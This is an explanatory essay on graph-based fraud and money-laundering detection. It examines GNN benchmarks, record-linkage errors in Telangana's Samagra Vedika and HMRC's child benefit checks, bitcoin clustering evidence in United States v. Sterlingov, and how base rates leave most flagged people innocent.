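| SALT-GAT | 0.855 | 0.782 |

The SALT-GNN paper gives three reasons for the failures. An average hides the spread of the payments, so a laundering scheme's many small transfers can have the same average as a shop's takings. It also hides the number of payments. Attention should help by picking out the relevant payers, but its weights must add up to one, so a revealing payer among thousands may get almost no weight. The proposed model, SALT-GNN, calculates the average, spread, minimum and maximum of the incoming payments, adjusts them for the number of payments, and combines them with the attention result in every round.

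The evidence is weaker on the IBM data. Among accounts with 50 to 99 incoming payments in the smaller IBM dataset, the two SALT versions reached an F1 of 0.74 and 0.75, against 0.71 for the best rival, a gap that could be due to chance. Several models did worst on accounts with only five to nine payments, so accounts with many payments are not the only difficult ones. All three datasets were synthetic. F1 also doesn't show how many honest shops and landlords a model flagged.

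### Is association fair evidence?

The argument for network scores is that fraudsters tend to deal with one another, so a link to a known fraudster makes it more likely that a person is involved in fraud. On this view, an authority may act on that likelihood if the action is mild, such as checking a file, and an innocent person can then clear the matter up.

Fraudsters deal with one another when they need partners, as in a chain of mules or the linked bankruptcies that *GOTCHA!* looks for. They also have links to innocent people, such as the shops where a mule buys groceries and the victim of every payment fraud. Investigators may create some of the apparent clustering of fraud. If they check the contacts of everyone they catch, they will record more fraud among those contacts than among people they never checked.

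A link can make fraud much more likely while the person is still probably innocent. The score of 0.35 in the worked example is five times 0.07, but if the scores are accurate probabilities, about two in three people with that score did nothing wrong. A good objection to using links is that they can come about entirely through someone else's decisions. Dan can stop forwarding money for strangers, but people can't control whether a brother does it. I don't think the more common objection, that links are mere statistics, succeeds, because evidence about conduct is statistical too. For example, money that leaves an account on the day it arrives may be going to a criminal or to a landlord.

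The severity of the action depends on the institution. Few people would object to an analyst opening Cleo's file because Ben had paid her. More would object to blocking her account before anyone has asked about the scooter. A score cannot determine whether money that merely passed through an account justifies a freeze.

Some people can also clear things up more easily than others. Cleo may still have the scooter advertisement, but a fraudster's relative usually has no comparable evidence, because people don't keep proof that they were unaware of something.

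### The victim, the relative and the shopkeeper

Ada, the victim, has only one neighbour, Ben, so her flagged share is 100% and her score is 0.80, the same as Dan's. Her link to Ben is strong evidence that a fraud took place, but not that she committed it. The bank could correct this by counting only incoming payments, which would lower Ada's score to 0.07. But the only incoming payment to Cleo, the seller, is from Ben, so this change would wrongly raise her score from 0.22 to 0.80.

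Suppose Ben's sister lives with him and has three other contacts. Ben is the only one of her four neighbours who is flagged, so she scores 0.17. Suppose she also shares a phone number with him and receives his half of the rent. If the model counts edges instead of people, three of her six edges lead to Ben and she scores 0.35, because one relationship counts as three pieces of evidence. SALT-GNN similarly treats several transfers between the same two accounts as separate messages. Ben's sister may have lent him her account, but that would be visible in her own payments, which are a much better reason to suspect her than a shared address.

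If Ben is one of a shopkeeper's 200 customers, the shopkeeper's score stays at 0.07. If the shopkeeper had only two customers so far, the score would be 0.35, mostly because the shop is new. Association is much stronger evidence when 30 of a shop's 40 payers have flags, which gives a score of 0.60. Thirty flagged customers are too many to put down to bad luck, so it's reasonable to ask for an explanation, though there may be an innocent one, for instance if the shop sells gift cards.

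### Scoring the shape of the payments

A different approach ignores the neighbours' flags and looks at the pattern of payments. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, do this for smurfing, in which criminals split a sum into small amounts and send it through several mules. In the pure form, one account pays several mules, the mules all pay the same final account, and they don't pay one another. The method compares the account's surroundings with this template:

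score = B − weighted average of N and F

B is the share of possible links that exist between the account's direct counterparties and the accounts two steps away. N is the same share among the direct counterparties, and F is the share among the accounts two steps away. The score lies between −1 and 1. If A pays three mules who all pay E, then B is 1, N is 0, and F drops out because only one account is two steps away, so A scores 1. If two of the mules also pay each other, one of the three possible links among the mules exists, so N is 1/3 and the score falls to 0.67.

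An investigator can understand such a score more easily than one from a graph neural network, but it can still be wrong for simple reasons. A mother who sends money to three children who rent from the same landlord also scores 1. So does Ada, on the payments in the scooter example. Her only counterparty is Ben, and every account two steps away from her must be linked to him, so B is 1. Ben gets 0.33. With the cut-off of 0.5 used in the tests, the system would flag Ada, the victim, and miss Ben, the mule. Real customers have more counterparties than Ada, and the method's developers also fed the scores into decision trees, along with statistics about the neighbours, partly to filter out simple chains of payments.

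They tested both versions on 66 artificial networks into which they had inserted smurfing schemes.

| Who acts as mule | Precision, score alone | Precision, with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in a scheme cut off from the rest | 29% | 87% |
| New accounts between existing ones | 24% | 78% |
| Existing accounts | 4% | 33% |

The case in the last row is the closest to a real mule who has a job and pays rent, and even the better version was wrong there about two-thirds of the time. The task was also easier in the smallest networks than it would be in a bank, because 40% to 74% of the accounts in those networks took part in laundering.

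The IBM data had a more realistic share of launderers. Fewer than one in 200 accounts qualified, counting an account as a launderer if more than a tenth of its payments were laundering. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring accounts, 16 were launderers when the smurfing score was used alone, and up to 175 with decision trees. GraphSAGE found 717, but only when it also had data such as the amounts and numbers of payments. With only the number of connections, it found 40. Most of its advantage therefore came from data about accounts' own payments and their neighbours' payments, and little from the pattern of links alone. The earlier review found that graph neural networks did badly on the same simulated data, but there each node was a payment and here each was an account.

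The developers also tried deleting hubs, as a bank might do with its utility companies and big retailers. Removing the ten busiest accounts deleted 5.5% of all links and none of the links in smurfing schemes, but it also deleted 29% of the laundering payments that fitted no known pattern. Deleting hubs wouldn't help Finn, because his twenty tenants are far too few to make his account a hub.

All these results assume that someone can see the whole network. In a further simulation, a single bank saw on average only 7% of the accounts and links within two steps of its customers, and the smurfing score no longer worked reliably. Pooling the data of the 50 largest simulated banks raised this to 42% and restored the modest performance the score had on the full network. Pooling would also let a customer's score depend on people who bank elsewhere.

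## When the records are linked wrongly

The scores in the worked examples depend on correct edges. Before scoring, someone has to decide which records belong to the same person. A mistake at that stage changes both a person's neighbours and the actions recorded for that person.

Entity resolution scores pairs of records for similarity and links those above a cut-off. Amnesty International (2024), which studied a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, explains that exact comparison would not work because clerks spell the same name in different ways, such as "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna". To save time, the software first sorts records into groups of plausible matches, a step called blocking, and compares pairs only within each group.

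The software can join the records of two people (a false merge) or leave one person's records apart (a missed link). The effect of either error depends on what the records contain. A missed link can help a guilty person, but it can also lead to a false accusation if the missing record would have cleared the accused.

### Three hundred trillion pairs

Suppose a benefit office checks 10 million claimants against 30 million records from other agencies. Any claimant could match any record, so there are 3 × 10¹⁴ possible pairs. If the software wrongly links one pair in 10¹¹, it makes 3,000 wrong links.

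That rate is hard to reach. If one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people share a full name, one in 25,000 share a date of birth and one in 100 share a town, then all three will match by chance in one in 25 billion pairs, or 12,000 of the 300 trillion.

Blocking reduces the work but not the number of coincidences. If the office compares only records with the same date of birth, about 12 billion pairs remain, and these include all 12,000 coincidences. The office will also never compare two records of the same claimant if a clerk mistyped the birth date in one of them.

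A similarity score can estimate how likely it is that two records belong to one person. Suppose that records of the same person agree on the name 90% of the time, on the date of birth 95% and on the town 80%. If records of different people agree on the name with probability 0.0001, agreement is 0.9 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,000 times as likely for one person as for two. The same calculation gives a factor of 23,750 for the date of birth and 80 for the town. Disagreement gives a factor below one, 0.1 for the name and 0.2 for the town. The software multiplies the factors, which assumes that the fields are unrelated. If each claimant has one true record in the other files, there are 30 million wrong pairs for every right one, so dividing the product by 30 million gives the odds of a match.

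| What the two records show | Product of the factors | Chance that they belong to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, birth date and town | 17 billion | 99.8% |
| Same name and birth date, different town | 43 million | 59% |
| The same, with a name ten times as common | 4.3 million | 13% |
| Same birth date and town, name spelled differently | 190,000 | 0.6% |

About four in ten pairs like the one in the second row belong to two different people, though most people would take them for a match. With a cut-off of 50%, the office links all such pairs and accepts the false merges. A cut-off of 90% avoids those merges but misses the six in ten that do belong to one person, who may have moved house. The last row shows why software needs to recognise similar spellings, though this will also bring in more people with similar names.

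Three thousand wrong links among millions of correct ones can still produce a large share of an office's accusations, because the office acts only on links that appear to disqualify a claimant, and few correct links do. If all 30 million records were car registrations, claimants were not allowed to own a car, and 7,000 of them secretly did, the office would make 10,000 accusations, and 3,000 would be false.

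### Samagra Vedika

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, links records about families, property, vehicles, electricity use and criminal history to decide who is eligible for welfare. It combines entity resolution with eligibility checks, and there is no public evidence that it scores people by their neighbours. It is therefore direct evidence about false edges but not about graph neural networks.

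According to Amnesty International, the government had more than 380 million individual records for developing the system. The matching appears to use names and addresses, plus dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names where a database has them. Comparing every pair among 380 million records means about 7 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. The false-match rate in the invented example would produce around 720,000 wrong links, but the real rate has not been made public.

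An investigation published in Al Jazeera, with support from the Pulitzer Center, describes a system that wrongly matched two men with similar names. Syed Ali, the late husband of a woman named Bee, had pulled a rickshaw. The system matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, and the authorities accepted the result. From 2014 to 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. It initially said that all of these were fraudulent, but the investigation found that several thousand of the exclusions were wrongful and came from faulty data.

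Linking errors probably explain only some of the 1.86 million cancelled cards. Some families were probably ineligible, and others may have lost their cards because the right record contained a wrong fact. The News Minute reported that the state had considered 17 parameters before cancelling. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify in person the more than 1.9 million cards it had cancelled after a 2016 directive from the national government. Bee and at least four other women also went to the state's High Court. According to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, the court found in November 2023 that two of the petitioners were eligible for food, but they still had to wait for new cards.

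An official defended the system in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, saying that its "efficiency rate" had risen from 84%, that staff personally verified cases in which the system had missed genuine beneficiaries, and that Al Jazeera had highlighted a single case. An efficiency rate is no more useful here than accuracy was for mule accounts, because it doesn't measure how likely a cancellation is to be wrong.

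Amnesty International spent a year trying to measure the errors. The state had bought the software from a private company, Posidex Technologies, and public agencies refused requests for information, saying the technology was proprietary. Amnesty therefore planned to run made-up records through EntityMatch, the company's general matching product, and see which ones it linked. The audit ended because access was too expensive.

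Without such a test, outsiders can only look at the incentives. Amnesty points out that the state's presentation to the World Bank began with the money saved and covered false accusations much later. A government that needs to justify the cost of a system has a reason to choose a low cut-off, since more matches mean more cancelled cards and larger reported savings, though this doesn't prove that Telangana chose one.

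### Families who flew out and came back by ferry

The UK tax authority, HMRC, made the opposite mistake when it looked for people who were claiming child benefit after moving abroad. Most of its errors came from missing records. It sent claimants' names, national insurance numbers, birth dates and addresses to the Home Office, which matched them with airline passenger data and identified people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The process used record matching and a simple rule, with no learned model. But if each journey is treated as a node joined to a traveller, the edge for the return journey was missing, so families who had come home appeared to have emigrated.

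The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes many such gaps in the data. Passengers who cancelled a trip at the last moment still appeared to have left. Families who flew out and returned by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel had no return record, and neither did people from Northern Ireland who flew home to Dublin and crossed the land border. Some records belonged to another traveller. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where somebody lived.

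In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first looked for signs of continuing employment in HMRC's own payroll data. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, those staff were not available, and managers judged the check too complicated for temporary workers. HMRC moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The period that the Home Office searched also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had begun. Some of the absences that the search returned had ended before the child was born.

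| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll data | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, HMRC used payroll data to clear 527 families without contacting them. In the rollout, it stopped payments to 5,327 families before checking information it already held.

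Published counts of the families affected differ. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives "over 8000", which excludes families cleared by the payroll check. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* puts the number above 17,000. The latest figures come from a letter to Parliament by HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). By 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with around 100 cases open. Roughly six in ten suspensions therefore affected families who were entitled to the money.

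Neither number is exact. The 14,400 may include some people who do live abroad, because HMRC began to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of evidence. The 9,300 may include eligible families who never answered the letter, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't respond. The 9,300 also isn't a count of fraudsters, since many people forget to report a move.

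Northern Ireland gives the clearest evidence that missing records caused the errors. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there, and 744 of the claimants, or 90%, turned out to be eligible. In the rest of the UK the share was about 60%. Cancelled trips could cause errors anywhere in the UK, but only Northern Ireland has a land border, and the data did not cover crossings there.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with ferry and tunnel data, a payroll check at the start, and no enquiries into people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. It also gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments. By late July, it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, of which almost half had proved ineligible. That share may rise, because in the first rollout most of the eligible families' cases closed first. Even with better records, the match is not a reliable sign that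 somebody has emigrated. An unreliable match does far less harm if HMRC asks claimants before it stops their payments.

### Who owns a bitcoin address

Police who trace bitcoin face the same problem without names or birth dates. Every payment is public, but it shows only the addresses involved, and one person can hold thousands of them. Companies such as Chainalysis sell software that groups addresses under a common owner, mostly by applying rules to payment patterns.

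Judge Randolph Moss's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), from a US criminal case, explains the most widely accepted rule for grouping addresses, called "co-spend" or common input. A payment can draw on several addresses, and the sender needs a private key, much like a password, for each of them. The software therefore treats them all as controlled by one party. If one payment uses addresses A and B and another uses B and C, all three go into one cluster.

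Another rule groups a payer's address with the address that receives the change. A bitcoin user can't spend part of a coin that arrived earlier, so the whole coin is spent and the remainder comes back, often to a new address. If somebody with 1 bitcoin pays a shop 0.3, the ledger shows 0.3 going to one address and 0.7 to another. The software has to guess which is the change, for instance by picking an address that has never appeared before. If the shop also uses a new address for every sale, the software can easily guess wrong and put the shop's address in the customer's cluster.

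The common-input rule has exceptions too. In a "CoinJoin", several people combine their payments into one transaction to confuse this kind of analysis. An exchange holds the keys for its customers, so even a correct cluster may contain the money of thousands of unrelated customers. One misread transaction can also create many false links, because it joins whole clusters. If it connects a group of 40,000 addresses with a group of ten, 400,000 pairs of addresses wrongly appear to have the same owner.

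Researchers can measure the errors when they know independently which addresses a service used. An article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC describes a study that tested co-spend clustering this way on three illicit services. This is the right kind of test, but three services are a small sample, and a rule that works for one may fail for another that handles its coins differently.

### United States v. Sterlingov

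Judge Moss had to decide whether a jury could hear evidence from software that groups Bitcoin addresses. Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, was accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a "mixer" that pools its users' coins to hide where they came from. According to L33tz and Baydakova, the government said that the mixer had handled about $336 million in bitcoin, $78 million of it linked to darknet markets. Two of the government's experts relied on Chainalysis Reactor, which groups addresses by applying rules and by using identifiers that the company has associated with particular services. The case concerned links between addresses made this way, not a learned model that scores people.

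Under the *Daubert* factors, US judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether other specialists accept it (Money Laundering News, *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial*, 2024). According to an official note to the rule on expert evidence, judges should also receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible" (Norton Rose Fulbright, *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test*).

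The defence called Reactor "junk science". Fortune (2024) reports that the defence's expert, Jonelle Still of the rival firm CipherTrace, described Chainalysis's attributions as "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees the industry. The judge accepted that some of the rules had not been peer reviewed and that Chainalysis did not record an error rate centrally. He nonetheless admitted the evidence on 29 February 2024, finding the software highly reliable and "if anything, conservative", meaning that it was more likely to leave addresses out than to add wrong ones. The defence could still challenge the evidence before the jury.

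One of his reasons was that anybody can check a cluster by hand against the public ledger, with hours of work. This is an advantage over a secret score, but the check mainly shows that the software applied the rule correctly. It can't always show whether the rule held for a particular payment, because the ledger doesn't record who controlled the keys.

The defence was also limited in how it could check the details. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions* reports that the judge let Sterlingov's lawyers see sensitive extra material about the clustering rules but barred Sterlingov from reading it, though he might have been the person best placed to spot an address that wasn't his.

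The jury convicted him in 2024, and the court sentenced him to 12.5 years in prison. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, an appeals court has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough. The rulings mean that US prosecutors can use such clusters in court without a published error rate. That rate is still missing, and a bank can freeze an account because of a cluster without first convincing a jury.

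### Why a better model doesn't help

Suppose the software merges Eva, from the scooter example, with a namesake who is a money mule. Eva's own feature is 0.2 and neither of her two neighbours is flagged, so she scored 0.07. The namesake received as much money as Eva, forwarded all of it within a day, and has two flagged neighbours. The merged account has an own feature of 0.6, and two of its four neighbours are flagged. The same formula now gives sigmoid(1.2 + 2 − 3) = 0.55, well above the threshold of 0.3.

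Suppose a bank wrongly merges the accounts of two people, one of whom is a mule, into a single node. The formula works as intended when it gives that node a high score, because somebody behind it is a mule. At a second bank, one woman really does hold two such accounts. The model receives the same numbers from both banks, so it must give the same score, however well its developers trained it. A more accurate model will assign a higher probability that the merged person is a mule.

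The usual tests won't reveal the problem either. If the bank confirmed the namesake as a mule, the merged record now carries that label. When the model flags the record, the flag counts as correct, so wrongly flagging Eva raises the model's measured precision.

The one exception is when the merged record contains a contradiction, such as card payments in two distant cities within the same hour. A model could learn to treat such a record as suspect, but it would then be doing entity resolution again, which it could do only if the merge had kept the times and places.

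A bank can at least record its doubt by keeping the two records as separate nodes, joined by an edge that means "possibly the same person". Eva would then have three neighbours, one of them flagged, and would score 0.22, which is below the threshold. However, a mule who really did open a second account under her own name would also score 0.22 on that account. An analyst can tell the two women apart with a passport or a phone call, but only if the file still shows that the link was a guess.

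## How many flagged people have done nothing wrong

Most of the people a bank's system flags may be innocent, even if the bank has linked every record correctly. The share who are innocent depends on the system's error rates and on how rare fraud is among the people it scores, and rarity often matters more.

To work it out, take a group of N accounts and call the prevalence p, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f. The group contains p × N fraudulent accounts, and the system flags a share r of them. It also flags a share f of the (1 − p) × N innocent ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

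precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Ahmad and Deodhar tested a graph neural network on Indian bank accounts, with p = 2.64%, r = 90.3% and f = 0.495%. The formula gives 0.0239 ÷ (0.0239 + 0.0048), so 83% of flags were correct, which matches the network's 337 correct flags and 68 false alarms.

Rearranging the formula separates the rarity of fraud from the quality of the model:

correct flags per wrong flag = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [r ÷ f]

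The first bracket is the odds before anyone looks at the flag, here one mule to 37 other accounts. The second is the strength of the flag as evidence, which is 183 here because a mule was that many times as likely to be flagged as an innocent customer. Multiplying the two gives about five correct flags for every wrong one.

### When fraud is rarer

If only one account in 1,000 belongs to a mule, the same flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 183:999, and the precision is 15%. The table applies the error rates from the Indian test to a million accounts.

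| Share of mules | Mules flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 38 (the Indian test) | 23,900 | 4,800 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 903 | 4,945 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 4,950 | 2% |

The system flags nearly the same number of innocent people in every row, because almost all customers are innocent in each and only the number of mules changes.

The lower rows are probably closer to what a bank would find among all its customers. Ahmad and Deodhar chose their test accounts to match the share of mules in the rest of the released data, and that share, 2.6%, is high. They put the share in a Norwegian bank's data well below 1%. *DELATOR* (Assumpção, Souza and colleagues, 2022) used data from Inter, a Brazilian digital bank, which had reported an even smaller share of its clients for suspected money laundering, about two in 100,000.

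Catching more mules would barely improve precision. At one mule in 1,000, a model that caught all of them with the same false-alarm rate would reach 17%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise precision to 27%. Precision would return to 83% only if the model flagged no more than about 180 innocent accounts in a million, 27 times fewer than in the table.

The 15% is uncertain because the false-alarm rate is based on only 68 false alarms. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be between about 0.4% and 0.6%, which would put the precision between 19% and 13%.

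The calculation also assumes that error rates stay the same when fraud gets rarer, but they may change. Tian, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions*, tested several methods on two simulated sets of payments, one with less laundering than the other. With less laundering, the precision of a tracing rule fell from 52% to 3%, and its recall fell too. The precision of PNA, a graph neural network that combines several statistics about each account's neighbours, fell only from 36% to 33%, so its false-alarm rate must have fallen as laundering became rarer. A bank can get a similar effect by raising its threshold, but it will miss more mules.

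In another respect, the table understates how many innocent people are flagged, because it counts only one round of scoring. If a bank scored every customer monthly and its errors were independent from month to month, 5.8% of innocent customers would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice the errors aren't independent. Finn's twenty rents look equally odd every month, for example. Fewer than 5.8% would therefore be flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

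### Measures that hide the problem

Accuracy mostly measures how many innocent customers the system leaves alone. In the Indian test, the graph model was 99.3% accurate, and the best tree-based model was 98.5% accurate even though it missed 151 of the 373 mules. A model that never flags anyone would have been 97.4% accurate. If only one account in 1,000 were a mule, that model would be 99.9% accurate and the graph model 99.5%, so a bank that chose by accuracy would choose the model that catches no one. Similarly, on the simulated payments with little laundering that Tian and colleagues used, a graph attention network was 99.8% accurate without catching a single case.

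The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen fraudster a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent person. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The measure doesn't depend on how common fraud is, so when fraud is rare, a model can have a high value even if nearly everyone it flags is innocent.

On Inter's data, the best graph-based version of DELATOR, the system that Assumpção and colleagues built, had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.905. The shares they report imply that, among a million clients, it would flag about 1,910 whom the bank had not reported and fewer than five whom it had, and would miss another 18 reported clients. About one flag in 400 would be correct, mainly because reported clients were so rare. The odds that a client had been reported were roughly 1 to 44,000 before any flag, and a flag multiplied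 them by about 108, compared with 183 for the Indian model.

Some of the flags counted as wrong may have hit launderers, because the bank's records treat every client it didn't report as innocent, even those it never examined. The true figure could therefore be better, though hardly by enough to make most of the flags right.

### Trees against graphs

The graph's usefulness depends on how many alerts the bank can review. Ahmad and Deodhar compared five models on the same accounts. Two were graph neural networks, one their own and the other RelGNN, a more elaborate design by other researchers. The other three were the tree-based models, which used 58 columns about each account's history, its customer and its branch.

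| Model | Mules in first 100 alerts | Mules in first 500 alerts | Mules flagged at own threshold | Innocent accounts flagged at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and Deodhar's graph model | 92 | 340 | 337 | 68 |
| RelGNN (graph) | 96 | 338 | 295 | 76 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 99 | 281 | 236 | 88 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 98 | 282 | 222 | 58 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 96 | 281 | 229 | 98 |

The first hundred alerts are the easy cases. Some mules pass on money so quickly and so often that a table of totals from their own payments is enough to identify them. The tree models also used each account's full history, while the graph model sampled at most 4,096 payments per account, which may have hurt its results here.

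The obvious mules run out after the first 100 alerts. In the next 400, the graph model found 248 more mules and XGBoost found 182. Ahmad and Deodhar think XGBoost most likely found fewer because it didn't receive the addresses and counterparties that accounts share, activity further out in the network, or the order of events, which is lost when software turns a history into totals.

A queue longer than the number of mules is also certain to include innocent accounts. There were only 373 mules, so even a perfect ranking would have put 127 innocent accounts in the first 500. The graph model put 160 there, which is close to the minimum. When a bank has its analysts review a fixed number of alerts, it partly determines how many innocent people they will investigate, whichever model it uses.

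LightGBM had the best F1 of the three tree models. It flagged the fewest innocent accounts of the five models, ten fewer than the graph model, but it also found 115 fewer mules. Its precision was 79%, close to the graph model's 83%, so the graph mostly helped to find mules that the trees missed and did little to make each flag more likely to be correct.

The neural network may not account for the whole difference. When Ahmad and Deodhar had their model sample fewer neighbours at the second and third steps, the area under its precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence, fell from 0.815 to 0.746. The trees scored between 0.721 and 0.733, so a setting that used slightly less computation would have removed most of the advantage. They also trained each graph model only once, so they can't tell how much of its score was due to chance.

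The trees were also at a disadvantage because they weren't given simple facts about the neighbours as extra columns, like the network features described earlier. GADBench, a 2023 benchmark by Jianheng Tang and colleagues, tested trees with such columns on ten datasets. According to Ahmad and Deodhar, it found that these trees matched models built specially for graphs. Ahmad and Deodhar's own comparison therefore supports using data about neighbours, but it doesn't settle whether a bank needs a graph neural network to do so. The difference could matter to someone contesting a flag, because a person can check a column such as "three of your payees have flags".

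Assumpção and colleagues' system uses graph neural networks to turn each client's position in the payment network into a list of 300 numbers, and LightGBM, a tree model, then scores the client from that list. They compared it with a tree model that received only 16 facts about each client, such as income and address. That model ranked clients much worse, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.653. But it had no transaction history, so the gap doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the network and how much from knowing what each client had paid and received.

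### A better ranking with a worse threshold

RelGNN was best at ranking the Indian accounts on both overall measures. But because of how its threshold was set, it caught 42 fewer mules than the simpler graph model and flagged eight more innocent accounts.

For each model, Ahmad and Deodhar used the threshold that gave the best F1 on the validation data, a set of accounts kept separate for this purpose. The threshold for their own model was 0.640, where small changes make little difference. For RelGNN it was 0.980, at the extreme end of the scale, and many mules can score close to such a threshold. If, for example, a tenth of mules score between 0.980 and 0.985, and scores on new accounts run 0.005 lower, the bank misses an additional tenth of mules even though the model hasn't changed.

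RelGNN still ranked accounts well. Its first 500 alerts contained 338 mules, compared with 340 for the other graph model. But at its threshold, it flagged only 371 accounts and missed 78 mules.

Ahmad and Deodhar randomly split accounts from the same banks and the same five years into validation and test sets. A bank that sets its threshold this year and uses it next year, after criminals have changed their habits, should expect a larger shift. The shift can also go the other way. If ordinary customers' scores rise, for instance because more people start using instant payments, a fixed threshold will flag more innocent customers.

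A score at the model's threshold of 0.640 doesn't mean a 64% chance that the account belongs to a mule. Ahmad and Deodhar trained the model to give each mule almost 37 times as much weight as an innocent account, which pushes the scores up.

### When someone looked at the output

All these figures come from comparing flags with a bank's existing records. A stricter test is to have people examine accounts the system has picked out. Assumpção and colleagues ranked all the clients of the bank Inter who had not triggered any of its rules in a certain period, and Inter's anti-money-laundering staff examined the 50 with the highest scores. The staff reported seven of the 50 to the authorities.

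The seven cases are a success for the system, since the existing rules had missed all of them, but the staff found no reason to report the other 43 of the 50 clients it ranked most suspicious. That is 86%, and with a sample of 50 the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 94%. The seven were only suspects, and the study doesn't report whether the suspicions were confirmed. The staff also didn't examine 50 clients chosen in a simpler way, such as those who came closest to breaking a rule, so it's unclear how much the graph contributed.

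Tian and colleagues' test covered far more accounts, from the Chinese payment platform Alipay and an online bank, E-Commerce Bank. The method follows money trails, without a neural network, to find smurfing schemes whose first and final accounts are at different institutions. For each account, the institution lists the cross-institution payments that the account's money flows into or comes from. If accounts at two institutions have very similar lists, they may be the source and destination of the same scheme. The institutions compare compressed fingerprints of the lists, so neither has to show the other its customers' payments.

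Tian and colleagues randomly selected 100 of the groups the method detected and checked whether the accounts in them had already been reported as illegal.

| Result | Groups |
|---|---|
| More than half of the accounts illicit | 59 |
| At least one illicit account, but not more than half | 39 |
| Not money laundering | 2 |

These figures imply a 2% error rate for groups, but the rate for individual people could be higher. If every group had ten accounts, the 59 groups in the first row would each contain six to ten illicit accounts, and the 39 in the second row one to five. In total, 39% to 79% of the accounts would be illicit, and the other 21% to 61% would have no report against them. Some of those would belong to mules whom nobody had caught yet, and others to people like Cleo, who sold something to the wrong buyer. The real groups surely varied in size, and Alipay keeps the total number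 of groups it detected confidential.

In Norway, researchers tested a graph neural network on data from DNB, the country's largest bank, by comparing its scores with labels, and reported strong results. Ahmad and Deodhar raise a problem with the test's design. The network used the complete graph with only the labels held back, and every account had the same cut-off date, regardless of when the bank had decided its label. The graph could therefore contain traces of the investigation. If a bank freezes a suspect's account, for example, the payments stop, and a model can learn to associate the sudden silence with the label "suspicious". Such a model does very well in a test but is much less useful on an account that nobody has investigated yet.

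Ahmad and Deodhar cut off each mule account's history the day before its investigation concluded, which removes the most obvious traces. Most of the money had probably moved by then, so the test doesn't fairly represent early detection. Innocent accounts have no investigation date, so their histories ended a day before their last payment. Any regular difference between the two kinds of ending could help the model in the test but not at a working bank. Ahmad and Deodhar write that the cut-off for innocent accounts would be better tied to an event that doesn't depend on the account's own activity.

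### The price of each mistake

How many wrong flags are acceptable depends on what the bank does with them. Let B be the harm of leaving a mule alone and C the harm of acting against an innocent customer. If the chance that a flagged person is a mule is q, doing nothing costs q × B on average and acting costs (1 − q) × C. Acting does less harm when

q > C ÷ (B + C)

If missing a mule is fifty times worse than having an analyst read an innocent person's file, the bank should open the file on any account with more than a 2% chance of being a mule. If blocking an innocent person's wages does as much harm as missing a mule, the bank should block only accounts with more than a 50% chance. With one mule in 1,000 accounts, the Indian model's flags are right 15% of the time on average, which would justify opening a file but not blocking wages. Flags just above the model's threshold are right less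 often than that, so the case for acting on them is weaker.

Neither B nor C appears in the F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally and ignores what happens to anybody afterwards.

Missed cases do harm. Ahmad and Deodhar cite a United Nations estimate that criminals launder 2% to 5% of world output every year and that the authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of it. Much of that money involves people like Ada, and a mule whom the bank stops can't empty another victim's account. But a wrongful block mostly harms the customer, while the bank may have to answer to a regulator for a missed launderer.

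Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage, paid a $7.5 million penalty in June 2026 for failing to file suspicious activity reports (SARs), the confidential reports that US financial firms must send to the authorities about customers they suspect. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), which Merrill accepted without admitting the findings, describes a program called Event Processor that collected alerts from automated monitoring and from employees, combined related ones into groups, and gave each group a risk score. Investigators received only groups that scored 20 points or more. The order doesn't mention a graph model, so the case is relevant to thresholds in general, but it isn't evidence of how accurate network scores are.

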